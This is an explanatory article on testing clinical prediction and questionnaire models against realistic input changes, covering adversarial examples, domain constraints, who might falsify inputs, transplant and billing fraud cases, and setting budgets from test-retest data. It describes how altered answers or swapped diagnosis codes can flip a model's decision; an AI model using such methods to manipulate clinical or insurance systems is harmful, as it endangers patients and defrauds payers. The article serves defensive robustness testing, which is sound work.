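# Testing clinical decision-support and questionnaire AI against small, realistic changes to its inputs

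## Clinical prediction models and how small input changes can mislead them

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns an estimate, such as the chance of death within four years, the chance that chest pain comes from the heart, or how soon the patient should see a doctor. Clinicians and health services use the estimate to decide who gets a test, a bed or a telephone call. Some models are weighted sums that a nurse could work out on paper, while others are neural networks or large language models whose workings nobody can follow by hand. All of them take their inputs from people and instruments. A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to an input, and even a small one can alter the estimate and the resulting care.

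### From a patient's answers to a decision

These models take four kinds of input: questionnaire answers, measurements, coded records and free-text messages. A questionnaire answer may be a yes or no, a choice from a list ("never", "sometimes", "often"), or a number, such as how many cigarettes a patient smokes. The program stores a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and a choice as a rank or a set of 0s and 1s. Measurements, such as blood pressure or blood glucose, come from an instrument and include its error. Coded records are the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that a hospital files under standard codes, often as much for billing as for care. Free-text messages are what patients type to a clinic or a chatbot, and a language model processes the words as written. Researchers call the first three kinds tabular data because they fit into a table with a row for each patient and a column for each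 fact.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in wide use, multiplies each input by a weight learned from past patients, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A neural network puts many more steps between the inputs and the total, but it commonly converts that total to a probability in a similar way. The health service then picks a decision threshold, the score above which the system recommends action. With a threshold of 10%, for example, everyone who scores above 10% gets a referral. A language model that sorts messages may return only a category such as "urgent" or "routine", and the border between categories then acts as the threshold.

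In some questionnaires, a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) describes a program that uses those answers and a string of zeros and ones marking which questions it has asked. At each step, it either asks another question or stops and makes a prediction. Liu points out that one altered answer enters the final score and can also steer the program away from questions about important symptoms.

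### Why a score near the threshold tips easily

An invented referral tool has a risk threshold of 10%, which corresponds to a z of about −2.20, and gives "breathless on the stairs" a weight of 0.7. A woman with a z of −2.25 has a risk of 9.5%, so the tool does not recommend a referral. If she changes only her answer about breathlessness from no to yes, her z rises to −1.55 and her risk to 17.5%, and the tool recommends a referral. A change of input that moves the score across the threshold is called a decision flip. For a man with a z of −4, the same change raises the risk from 1.8% to 3.6%, and the tool still does not recommend a referral.

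If a model decides by whether a weighted sum w·x is above or below zero, the smallest change to the input x that reaches the border has length |w·x| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that small changes are enough when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. The model does not need to be complex for this to happen. Any tool that cuts a continuous score at a fixed point will treat some pairs of nearly identical patients differently, so a flip right at the border proves little by itself. It matters more how many patients are close to the border, and how far from it a patient can be and still cross it after a realistic change.

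### Adversarial examples and how testers count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites demonstrations against spam filters from as far back as 2004. The usual formal definition requires that the distance between the altered input and the original be at most ε, and that the model's output for the altered input differ from the true label. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from work on images.

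The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change a test allows. Testers usually state it after rescaling every input to a common range, which obscures how large the change is in the original units. If age runs from 0 to 100 years and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 on each input lets age change by ten years. For a yes/no question, a shift of 0.1 doesn't produce a valid answer. Because inputs differ so much in scale, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, prefer to count how many inputs have changed.

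Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the weighted sum to explain how changes too small to see can fool a model. Adding a small change η to the input x changes the sum from w·x to w·x + w·η, where w is the vector of weights. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore increases with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε. They demonstrated this with a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model erred on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images altered by 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change that leaves the digits legible.

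A model that reads photographs can be misled by many tiny changes, while one that reads forms can be misled by a few changed answers. Invented weights illustrate the difference. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the aimed change shifts the sum by about 10.5. With the same ε, twenty questions with an average weight of 0.5 would shift it by only 0.07. But a yes/no answer can't change by 0.007, and switching a single answer from no to yes shifts the sum by 0.5.

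The tester's access to the model also matters. A white-box tester has full knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box tester sees only its outputs, which may be a probability or just a decision. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but are used mainly because they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do.

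Testers summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, which papers define differently. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, count the share of cases whose classification changes, while Dyrmishi and colleagues count the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong. If a model already misjudges 12 patients in 100, an attack that changes nothing scores 0% by the first measure and 12% by the second, unless the tester removes those 12 patients beforehand. For a clinical tool, the share of tested cases in which the attack produced a decision flip is a plainer figure. It is worth reporting separately for each direction, because a sick patient who drops below the threshold faces different dangers from a healthy one who rises above it. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) similarly defines the attack success rate for one class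 at a time.

### A form has no invisible changes

Adversarial changes to photographs are usually required to be invisible to people. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same attack algorithm applied to a photograph and a health record. The altered picture of a sleeping koala looks just like the original, while the altered diabetes record contains visibly different numbers. Because anyone can read every answer on a form, any change to it is visible.

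*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an attacker who must leave a given input looking untouched from one who may submit anything that a person would accept as real. It calls the second attacker's submission a "non-suspicious input". Most clinical forms fit that description, because the nurse who reads the form does not have the original to compare it with. The altered form therefore has to be believable, but how far it differs from the original hardly matters. The fit is imperfect where a clinic keeps last year's answers, because a patient who has lost six centimetres of height since then will attract attention.

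It is harder to settle who must find a change believable. Ballet and colleagues observe that almost anyone can judge a photograph, but judging a row of facts takes expertise, and an expert checks some columns more closely than others. In their example, a loan applicant leaves his salary alone and changes the number of his pets. Their attack, which penalises changes to important columns, flipped the model's decision in almost 95% of cases on three of four credit datasets and in 86% on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but they fell more on columns that an expert would be less likely to check. The smallest change may therefore not be the least noticeable. How much less noticeable these changes were is uncertain, because Ballet and colleagues used each column's correlation with the outcome as a stand-in for the expert,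 and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) reports that nobody had compared this or rival measures with human judgement.

An altered row can also be noticeable without an expert, because a limit on its distance from the original row does not account for which values normally occur together. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that a standard image attack, applied to a well-known dataset on adults' incomes, produced rows that visibly differed from the rest of the data.

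Changed inputs therefore need to obey domain constraints, the rules that determine whether an input is possible in the clinical setting. One such rule is that the answer to a yes/no question must be yes or no. Mathov and colleagues add that a patient's blood type stays the same and that the year of death cannot come before the year of birth. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules of this sort from network traffic and phishing data. They found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from leading attack algorithms violated the rules, so a simple checker could discard them. Enforcing the rules raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

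Rules about which inputs are valid do not guarantee that a model is safe. Sheatsley and colleagues found valid adversarial examples far harder to produce, but Mathov and colleagues, who built the rules into their attack and tested it on three datasets, judged models of mixed tabular data just as susceptible as image models. Patients also vary more freely than network protocols allow traffic to vary. A questionnaire admits a huge number of believable combinations of answers, which probably gives an attacker more room than network traffic does.

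A realistic change must obey the rules, and someone must be able to make it without anyone catching it at once. A constraint-aware attack searches for adversarial examples only among realistic changes. Attacks designed for images do not easily accommodate the rules, so Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, built general tools for handling them. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) separates attacks that edit a model's numerical inputs directly from attacks that alter the real object, such as a PDF file. A patient normally cannot edit the stored numbers, but she can give a different answer, which may change several numbers together. If she understates her weight, her body mass index falls as well.

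### Manipulation, error and ordinary variation

Inputs can change through deliberate manipulation, honest error, or ordinary variation in how people answer. A patient who hides her smoking is manipulating the form. A patient who reads "in the past month" as "ever" has made an honest error, as has a clerk who types 180 for 130. In ordinary variation, a man whose lungs have not changed may truthfully tick "sometimes" on Monday and "often" on Thursday. The stored record looks the same whatever the cause, but Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples by the attacker's intention, so only deliberate manipulation produces them.

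What a tester can learn from a flip also depends on its cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than the precision of its inputs. For blood pressure, that precision is limited by the error of the cuff, and for questionnaire answers it is limited in a similar way by ordinary variation. If the man's Monday and Thursday answers lead to different care, the difference reflects nothing about his health. When a patient lies, however, the model may be right to change its output, because it ought to respond to what patients report. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan form on which the single change from "employed" to "unemployed" would rightly lead the bank to refuse the loan. Likewise, a tool that sends a man to hospital because he falsely reports crushing chest pain has done what a doctor would do. The worrying flips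 are those caused by an answer a clinician would have thought minor.

Random mistakes usually do less harm than changes chosen to mislead a model, because the effects of random mistakes tend to cancel, as Goodfellow and colleagues explain. If n inputs have equal weights and all change by the same amount, a deliberately misleading change shifts the weighted sum about √n times as far as a typical random one. That is nearly 400 times for the photograph above and between four and five times for the twenty questions. Real mistakes affect only a few answers, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, random mistakes can come much closer to the worst case on a short form than on an image, so tests designed for deliberate attacks are also somewhat relevant to patients' accidental errors.

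Published research gives little help in checking this. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures from their taxonomy, and Dyrmishi and colleagues, who reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, left out methods that make random changes without an adversarial aim. Even deliberate attacks on risk scores have received little attention. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 41.1% of the studies concerned diagnosis from images and about 2% concerned disease risk prediction.

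## Who could change the inputs, and why

A change is realistic only if someone could make it, so a test of a clinical model should begin with the people who supply its inputs. For each input, the tester writes down who could alter it, what that person would gain, whether the change would raise or lower the score, and who would notice before anyone acted on the result. Testers who leave out the direction waste effort on changes that people have little reason to make. For example, an attack that makes smokers appear to be non-smokers may succeed as often as one that does the reverse, but few patients have a reason to appear to be smokers.

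### Patients and the people who answer for them

Patients may exaggerate symptoms to get an earlier appointment or a medicine. They may conceal drinking or drug use out of shame, or for fear of losing a job or a driving licence. A patient who overstates pain can also understate drinking on the same form. A parent, spouse or carer who answers for a patient knows less about the symptoms and has wishes of their own. An exhausted daughter may stress her father's confusion so that a hospital will admit him. A violent partner may report an injury as a fall.

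False answers to British online pharmacies that sell weight-loss injections are well documented. The drugs are licensed for patients who have a body mass index of 30 or more, or who are in the overweight range and have a related condition such as high blood pressure. In *Health? or Hype?*, an undercover investigation by the consumer organisation Which?, a tester gave a true weight in the overweight range, falsely claimed to have high blood pressure, and supplied a fake address for a family doctor. Four pharmacies sent the drug without checking. Four others refused a consultation without a genuine doctor's details, and two more asked for proof of high blood pressure.

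The false answer satisfied a fixed rule that human prescribers apply, and Which? mentions no AI model. The lie may not have changed all four decisions, because one of the pharmacies, Voy, told Which? that it prescribes to anyone with a body mass index of 25 or more, even without a related condition. To prove that a false answer changed a decision, a tester must also submit the form with the honest answer.

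Tighter checks have changed what people falsify. In 2024, Which? testers got through several pharmacies' online consultations with a false weight. In 2025, the regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, issued *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance*, which says that prescribers of these drugs should not rely on a questionnaire alone. They should verify weight, height or body mass index in another way, such as through a video consultation or the patient's records, and a telephone call is not enough.

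Photographs were a weak check. Which?'s *What to know about accessing weight-loss jabs privately* reports that when pharmacies asked for a picture of the customer's feet on the scales, it was easy to reach the minimum weight with a heavy backpack. In STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*, an ITV News reporter used basic editing software to widen the waist, face and body in photographs, and received prescriptions from three companies within a week. Three women told the reporter they had got the drug in the same way. Pharmacies that required live video blocked the edited images. According to Aesthetic Medicine's *Investigation reveals patients are using AI and editing tools*, the regulator inspected all three companies, found two below standard and kept the third under investigation.

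These investigations show that a form can let false answers through, but not how often patients try this. They also suggest that people who want a particular result will look for whichever input nobody verifies, so a tester needs to revise the list whenever a check changes. A patient can also fill in an online form repeatedly, changing her answers until she gets approval, which is a black-box attack carried out by hand. The General Pharmaceutical Council wants automated systems to flag people who order through several accounts.

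### Clinicians who alter the record

Clinicians can enter measurements, word the notes and choose the diagnoses, so they have more ways than patients to change a score. The clearest evidence comes from liver transplants in Germany, which has allocated livers since 2006 by a formula called MELD. It predicts the risk of death within three months from three blood values: bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of clotting. Because dialysis distorts creatinine, the calculation uses a fixed value of 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains. The standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57, so for a patient whose true creatinine is 1.0 mg/dl, a false report of dialysis adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40.

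Doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen sent such reports to Eurotransplant, which allocates the organs. Rehsmann (2023), in *A revealing scandal*, reports that 75% of the cases investigated there involved falsified records. Some of the patients were not on dialysis, while others had tumours outside the accepted limits or had not abstained from alcohol for the required six months. A clinic in Leipzig compared its transplant lists with its patient records and found that only 17 of 54 patients listed with kidney failure were on dialysis, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*. Auditors later examined all 24 German liver programmes and found systematic and deliberate misstatements in four, according to *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, published by the bioethics centre DRZE.

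MELD is a fixed formula, not an AI model, and anyone who knew it could see which input to change. Falsifying that input moved the patient nearer the top of the list and gave the surgeon an operation. The director of another clinic in the scandal told Rehsmann that colleagues judged one another by the number of transplants, which at his clinic had risen from 47 to 85 a year by the time the fraud came to light. An anonymous caller, not routine checks, exposed the falsified data at Göttingen. Courts acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015 and 2017, in part because tampering with medical data was not a crime when he was alleged to have done it.

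In an American case, the alleged false entries had the opposite effect. In early 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Houston transplant surgeon with five counts of making false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* that his entries made patients on the waiting list ineligible for donor livers without their knowledge or that of other staff. The eligibility criteria are again fixed rules. Newsday reports that prosecutors gave no motive and that one patient was ineligible for about 149 days. The case was still before the court in August, according to Click2Houston (2026), and the surgeon is presumed innocent.

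If the allegations are true, a tester who assumed that surgeons only push their own patients up the list would have missed the danger. Law&Crime, citing the Justice Department, also reports that a record at the hospital once specified a 300-pound toddler as the required donor. This suggests a missing domain constraint, since comparing age with weight would have rejected that entry.

### Organisations that earn more for some categories

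A hospital or insurer can change many records at once and may have a financial reason to do it. Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people, pays insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses. In January 2026, affiliates of the health company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes to raise these payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the government's complaint, covering 2009 to 2018, alleged that Kaiser used data-mining programs to find missing codes, added them to patients' records as addenda, and used financial incentives, among other tactics. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud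 Settlement* describes a former employee's lawsuit, which claims that doctors often amended files months after a visit, sometimes with diagnoses that did not exist. Bloomberg's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability.

The payment is set by a formula, and the alleged change was to the diagnosis codes used in it. Software helped the organisation that supplied the data find changes that would increase its payment. Such codes can also affect care, because a clinical model that uses the same record will treat a diagnosis added for payment as a fact about the patient, and will usually score that patient as sicker.

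In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues pointed out that American insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims, while hospitals and doctors want those claims approved at the highest price. Many providers already upcode, meaning they bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson and colleagues saw this as a forerunner of attacks on AI, and expected that adversarial methods could automate the search for codes that maximise payment or avoid a refusal.

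Some of their examples contain no false statement. They cite a medical society's website, which advises doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the components of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to refuse claims that combine it with obesity. In an invented case, a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid adds selected codes or phrases to get past an insurer's risk model. In their sample note, "back pain" becomes "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" becomes "alcohol dependence", and the predicted risk falls from high to low. "Back pain" and "lumbago" are synonyms, but doctors have long used "dependence" for a more serious condition than "abuse", so even a carefully chosen example can alter the clinical meaning.

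### Adapting to a known rule

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. The theory assumes that people know the decision rule and change their inputs whenever the gain exceeds the burden of doing so. Suppose a clinic treats everyone who scores at least 20 on a symptom questionnaire. Treatment is worth 7 units to each patient, and each point of exaggeration carries a burden of 2 units in effort and fear of discovery. A patient will add up to three points, a burden of 6, but not four, a burden of 8. Everyone with a true score of 17, 18 or 19 therefore reports 20 and gets treated. If the clinic foresees this, it can raise the threshold to 23, which patients with a true score of 20 or more will exaggerate to reach and those with 19 or less will not. The clinic then treats exactly the patients it meant to treat, provided that they exaggerate, but honest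 patients with true scores of 20 to 22 go untreated.

The theory limits a change by its cost to the person making it, which suits a questionnaire better than a distance such as ε. That cost is hard to measure, though, and people do not always know the decision rule. German surgeons knew the MELD formula, but Finlayson (2019) writes in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that most clinicians he talks to feel they get no formal feedback on how insurers reach decisions, and that billing staff find successful combinations of codes by guessing and checking.

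People can also adapt to a rule by changing the facts instead of the report. In October 2018, the US system for allocating donor hearts began giving higher priority to patients on certain temporary devices, including a balloon pump placed in the aorta. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* notes that doctors then used these devices more often and longer-term pumps, which the new rule ranked lower, less often. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined patients with three less common types of heart disease. Most joined the waiting list at the fourth of six urgency levels but tended to have moved up to the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps.

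This was a fixed rule too, and the records may have been accurate. Some of the patients may have needed the pump on medical grounds, but a data check can't distinguish them from patients who were given it to raise their priority, because both groups really had the pump. Human review has also rejected few requests from heart candidates. Centres can ask a review board for an exception to the criteria, and *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that 30–40% of listings have an exception and that more than 95% of requests are approved. Patients listed by exception are also less likely to die while waiting than those who meet the standard criteria, which suggests that many are less urgent cases. A tester who writes "review board" in the column for who would check may also want to find out how often the board refuses.

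### Intruders and automatic note-taking

An intruder who breaks into a device or a data feed could alter readings without involving a patient or clinician. The motive might be extortion, sabotage or harm to a particular person. Finlayson thinks it is possible in theory but unlikely that people will hurt patients this way. Methods for hacking pacemakers had existed for more than a decade, Finlayson points out, but few people seemed motivated to use them. This argument depends on attackers lacking a motive, so it would not reassure a hospital that someone wanted to extort. The doctors, organisations and customers in the cases above all used access they already had, so none of them had to break in.

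Software can also change an input without anyone intending it. *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), a preprint about the coding systems that turn consultations into data, cites estimates that AI documentation tools inflate recorded symptom levels by 30–51%. It argues that attackers could exploit such distortions, and proposes six classes of attack. Another preprint, *The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026), describes a simulation with 1,000 synthetic patients. A small distortion that persisted and grew raised the total error from 0.31 to 2.94, while a single large one raised it only to 0.39. If real systems behave like this, a test that alters one form at a time would miss an organisation that shifts every record slightly. Both preprints are proposals that have not passed peer review, and the first calls its list of attacks anticipatory.

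### How much priority these attacks deserve

In his FAQ, Finlayson writes that adversarial attacks are "nowhere close" to being the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare. He worries more about models used on patients unlike those in their training data, models that rely on accidental patterns instead of real signs of disease, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis. He wrote about attacks anyway because senior people at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning and generally did not know that adversarial examples existed. His other reason, which he calls perhaps the most important, is that adversarial tests reveal a model's worst-case performance and show that it has not learned which input changes should not affect its output.

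Critics of an earlier paper had called such attacks unrealistic. Finlayson conceded that attacks on medical images were still hypothetical, but maintained that insurance claims were a valid concern because providers already shape their data to get a result. The German transplant cases and the British pharmacy cases support his point about motive. They give less reason to fear sophisticated techniques, because the targets were fixed rules and human prescribers, and a false dialysis report or a backpack was enough. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare.

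The priority of this testing therefore depends on the tool. Finlayson suggests asking whether the person who sends the data and the person who runs the model want different results, and accepts that in many settings they do not. A questionnaire that rations appointments often does create such a conflict. His point about worst-case performance applies even where nobody has a motive to change the inputs, since an honest mistake can produce the same altered answer as a lie.

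### A worked table for a triage questionnaire

The table below covers an invented questionnaire for adults with chest pain or breathlessness, in which a higher score means more urgent care. Its entries are judgements about what is plausible, not measured frequencies. A tester can turn them into separate attacks, each limited to the inputs that one person controls and the direction in which that person would want to change them. For example, a patient who hopes for an earlier appointment can overstate both pain and breathlessness but can't rewrite the hospital's diagnosis codes. An attack that changes all of these at once assumes cooperation between people who may never have met.

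| Input | Who could change it | What they would gain | Direction of the score | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of chest pain | Patient | An earlier appointment, or avoiding a hospital stay | Up for the first, down for the second | A nurse, if one calls back |
| Alcohol and drug use | Patient | Privacy, or keeping a job or driving licence | Down | Often nobody before the decision |
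| Confusion or falls in an older relative | Carer who fills in the form | Admission and a rest from caring, or hiding neglect | Up for the first, down for the second | A clinician who speaks to the patient alone |
| Blood pressure measured at home | Patient, or a badly fitted cuff | Faster care or reassurance; nothing if the cuff is at fault | Either | Clinic staff, when they repeat the reading |
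| Pulse and breathing rate taken at the clinic | Nurse or doctor | A bed for a worrying patient, or fewer urgent cases on a busy shift | Up for the first, down for the second | A colleague who measures again |
| Past diagnoses from the record | Coder, or an organisation that earns more for sicker patients | Higher payments | Usually up | A payment auditor, perhaps years later |
| Symptoms pre-filled from an earlier consultation note | AI documentation software | Nothing | Probably up | The clinician who signs the note, and the patient if the form displays it |
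| Oxygen level sent by a home device | Intruder, or a loose sensor | Extortion or sabotage; nothing if the sensor is at fault | Either | Security staff, or a nurse who sees that the reading contradicts the patient's account |

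## Defining which input changes are realistic

Patients can't enter every possible value, even for answers they control. An online form with a pain scale from 0 to 10 won't accept 14, and staff will probably follow up if a man reports being pregnant. Testers have to choose these domain constraints, and the perturbation budget, before they run an attack, because these choices can change how robust the same model appears.

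### Kinds of rule

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sorts domain constraints into four types: which inputs an attacker can modify, the bounds of each input, whether each input is a continuous number, a whole number or a category, and how inputs relate to one another. The table splits these types further. A prime (′) marks the value after the change.

| Kind of rule | Clinical example | In symbols |
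|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | A pain score runs from 0 to 10 | 0 ≤ pain ≤ 10 |
| Whole numbers | A patient has had two falls or three, never 2.4 | falls is 0, 1, 2, … |
| One category at a time | A patient has never smoked, used to smoke, or smokes now | never + former + current = 1 |
| Input that cannot change | Blood group stays the same | group′ = group |
| One direction only | The number of past births can rise but not fall | births′ ≥ births |
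| Relation between inputs | Body mass index follows from weight and height | BMI = weight / height² |
| If-then | Anyone who is pregnant is female | pregnant = 1 ⇒ sex = female |

Smoking status needs its own rule because programs often store it as three columns, one per category, each set to 0 or 1. An attack that changes these columns independently can produce a record of a patient who smokes now and has never smoked. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by switching the whole category at once.

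Whether a change to an input is realistic depends on who makes it. A clerk can record the wrong blood group even though a patient can't change hers. The same distinction applies to facts that can change in only one direction. Someone who has had asthma will always have had it, but their answer can still change from yes to no. *Reliability of self-reported health risk factors and chronic conditions questions* describes a telephone survey that asked South Australians twice whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with asthma. The first time 14.3% said yes, the second time 13.0% did, and 6.5% changed their answer. Those figures imply that more than a quarter of the people who first said yes later said no. A test that lets "ever" answers change only from no to yes would miss all of these reversals.

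### The permitted set and its budget

For a patient's record x, the permitted set contains every altered record x′ that satisfies all the rules and lies within the budget:

P(x) = { x′ : x′ satisfies every rule in Ω, and d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

Here Ω is the list of rules and d measures the distance between the two records. The later paper *Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses a definition of this form and counts any altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack. Some attacks try to satisfy the rules by adding a penalty for each one broken. A clinical test needs a separate set of allowed changes for each person who could make them, because each person controls different inputs.

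The distance d can be a poor guide to which changes are realistic. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* limits the straight-line distance to 0.5 on all four of its datasets, one of which records the survival of patients in intensive care. Suppose a tester rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and applies that limit to a questionnaire. Flipping a yes/no answer changes it by 1, so the limit rules out every such flip, but it allows four blood results to each shift by a quarter of their range at the same time.

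Ben-Tov and colleagues let each ordered input move by up to a thirtieth of its range and put no distance limit on categories, although one version of their attack tries to change as few inputs as possible. For a question with five answers from "never" to "always", the allowed changes would then depend on how the programmer chose to store the answer. If it is stored as a rank, the attack can't change it, because even one step is a quarter of the range. If it is stored as one of five categories, the attack can jump from "never" to "always".

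### Four properties of an altered record

People use "realistic" for four properties that don't always occur together. A record is valid if every entry has the right format and an allowed value. It is plausible if some patient could have it. It escapes notice if nobody who handles it would question it in time. The fourth property is that the patient's true condition is the same as before the change.

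Many data checks test only whether each entry is valid. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, which examined cancer registries, gives the example of a woman with a prostate tumour. Both entries are valid, but the study classes the combination as impossible. This is too strict, since a transgender woman may have a prostate and a record that gives her sex as female. A man with a breast tumour is improbable but plausible, so rarity is a poor test of plausibility. The experts who reviewed the registry's records could judge whether the records made medical sense, but could not verify that they described the patient correctly.

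A common framework for judging health records, quoted in *Transforming Primary Care Data Into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership*, defines plausibility as "the believability or truthfulness of data values". The two differ, because a believable value can be false. Whether a false value is noticed depends on what the checker can see. For example, an online form will accept 60 kg as a plausible weight for a man of average height, but a nurse will notice the error if the man in front of her is much heavier.

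Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with whether altered records were feasible, 11 with whether they were plausible, and only 6 with whether the correct answer stayed the same. This last question determines whether a changed prediction is an error. Suppose a tester changes a woman's breathlessness from "sometimes" to "often" in her record, and the tool's recommendation changes from routine to urgent. If her breathing is the same and she just answered differently, the two recommendations can't both be right. If the new answer means that her breathing has worsened, "urgent" may be correct. The altered record is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the record can't distinguish them.

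Simonetto and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct answer stays the same when an input changes. This is reasonable when the response to a vague question shifts by one step, but much less so when it jumps from no chest pain to crushing chest pain. If the patient lied, their condition is also unchanged, but it may be better to check the response than to change the model.

In one of the reviewed studies, Kireev and colleagues object to any requirement that the correct answer stay the same. They argue that a threat is real whenever an attacker gets what they want with a feasible record. This makes sense for someone guarding against fraud. If a surgeon fits an unnecessary balloon pump to move a patient up the heart transplant list, the patient's state has changed, but the health service still wants to know. However, such a case doesn't show that the model misjudged anything, so a tester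 should say whether the result is evidence of a loophole or of a mistake by the model.

The difficulty is greater for a risk score, because nobody can observe a single patient's true risk. One workable test is to show clinicians the original and altered records and ask whether the two patients should get the same care. If they should, it is an error for the system's decision to change between the records, regardless of which record is accurate.

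### Setting the budget in answer steps

Testers can decide how much ordinary variation to allow by asking people the same questions twice and measuring how much their answers change when their health has not. Researchers call the agreement between the two sets of answers test-retest reliability and often report it as kappa, which is 0 when the answers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

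The South Australian survey also asked people to rate their overall health on five levels from "excellent" to "poor". The share who chose "fair" fell from 16.2% to 9.7% between interviews, and kappa was 0.60, with a plausible range from 0.46 to 0.75. The published agreement of 85.8% evidently gives credit for answers that were close but not identical. The study compares it with 64.3% agreement expected by chance, whereas with these answers exact matches would occur by chance only about 29% of the time. More than 14.2% of people must therefore have changed their answer.

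When a condition is rare, kappa can make answers seem less consistent than they are. For "heart disease (ever)", 96.8% of people gave the same answer twice, yet kappa was only 0.52, because nearly everyone says no and chance alone would produce 93.1% agreement. A tester who wants to know how many patients change their answers needs the raw counts.

The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, has nine questions that each score 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27 and each point is one answer step. *Charting the course of depression care* combined eight studies with 1,208 people and put the test-retest reliability of the total at 0.82, with very large differences between studies. A standard formula turns that figure into points. If r is the reliability and SD the spread of scores between patients, the typical difference between one person's two totals is

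SD × √(2(1 − r))

With an assumed SD of 5 points, a reliability of 0.82 implies ordinary variation of 3 points. *Validation of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) as a screening tool* tested an Afaan Oromo version on pregnant women and found a one-week reliability of 0.98, which would imply variation of 1 point with the same SD. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10, so a patient who scores 8 could easily cross it through ordinary variation in the first case but seldom in the second. Testers should therefore use figures from patients like their own.

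The reliability of a total score also doesn't show which answers changed. *Development, reliability and factor analysis of a self-administered questionnaire* gives kappas for single questions from another mental-health questionnaire, which 45 health professionals filled in twice, two weeks apart. The kappas ranged from 0.54 for feeling tired to 0.93 for weight gain, with 0.76 for thoughts about death. In *Test-retest reliability of health behavior items in the Community Health Survey*, 159 South Koreans answered 28 questions again after two to three weeks, and questions about habits had higher kappas than questions about awareness or attitudes. A test that allowed the same amount of change in every answer would therefore allow too much for some questions and too little for others.

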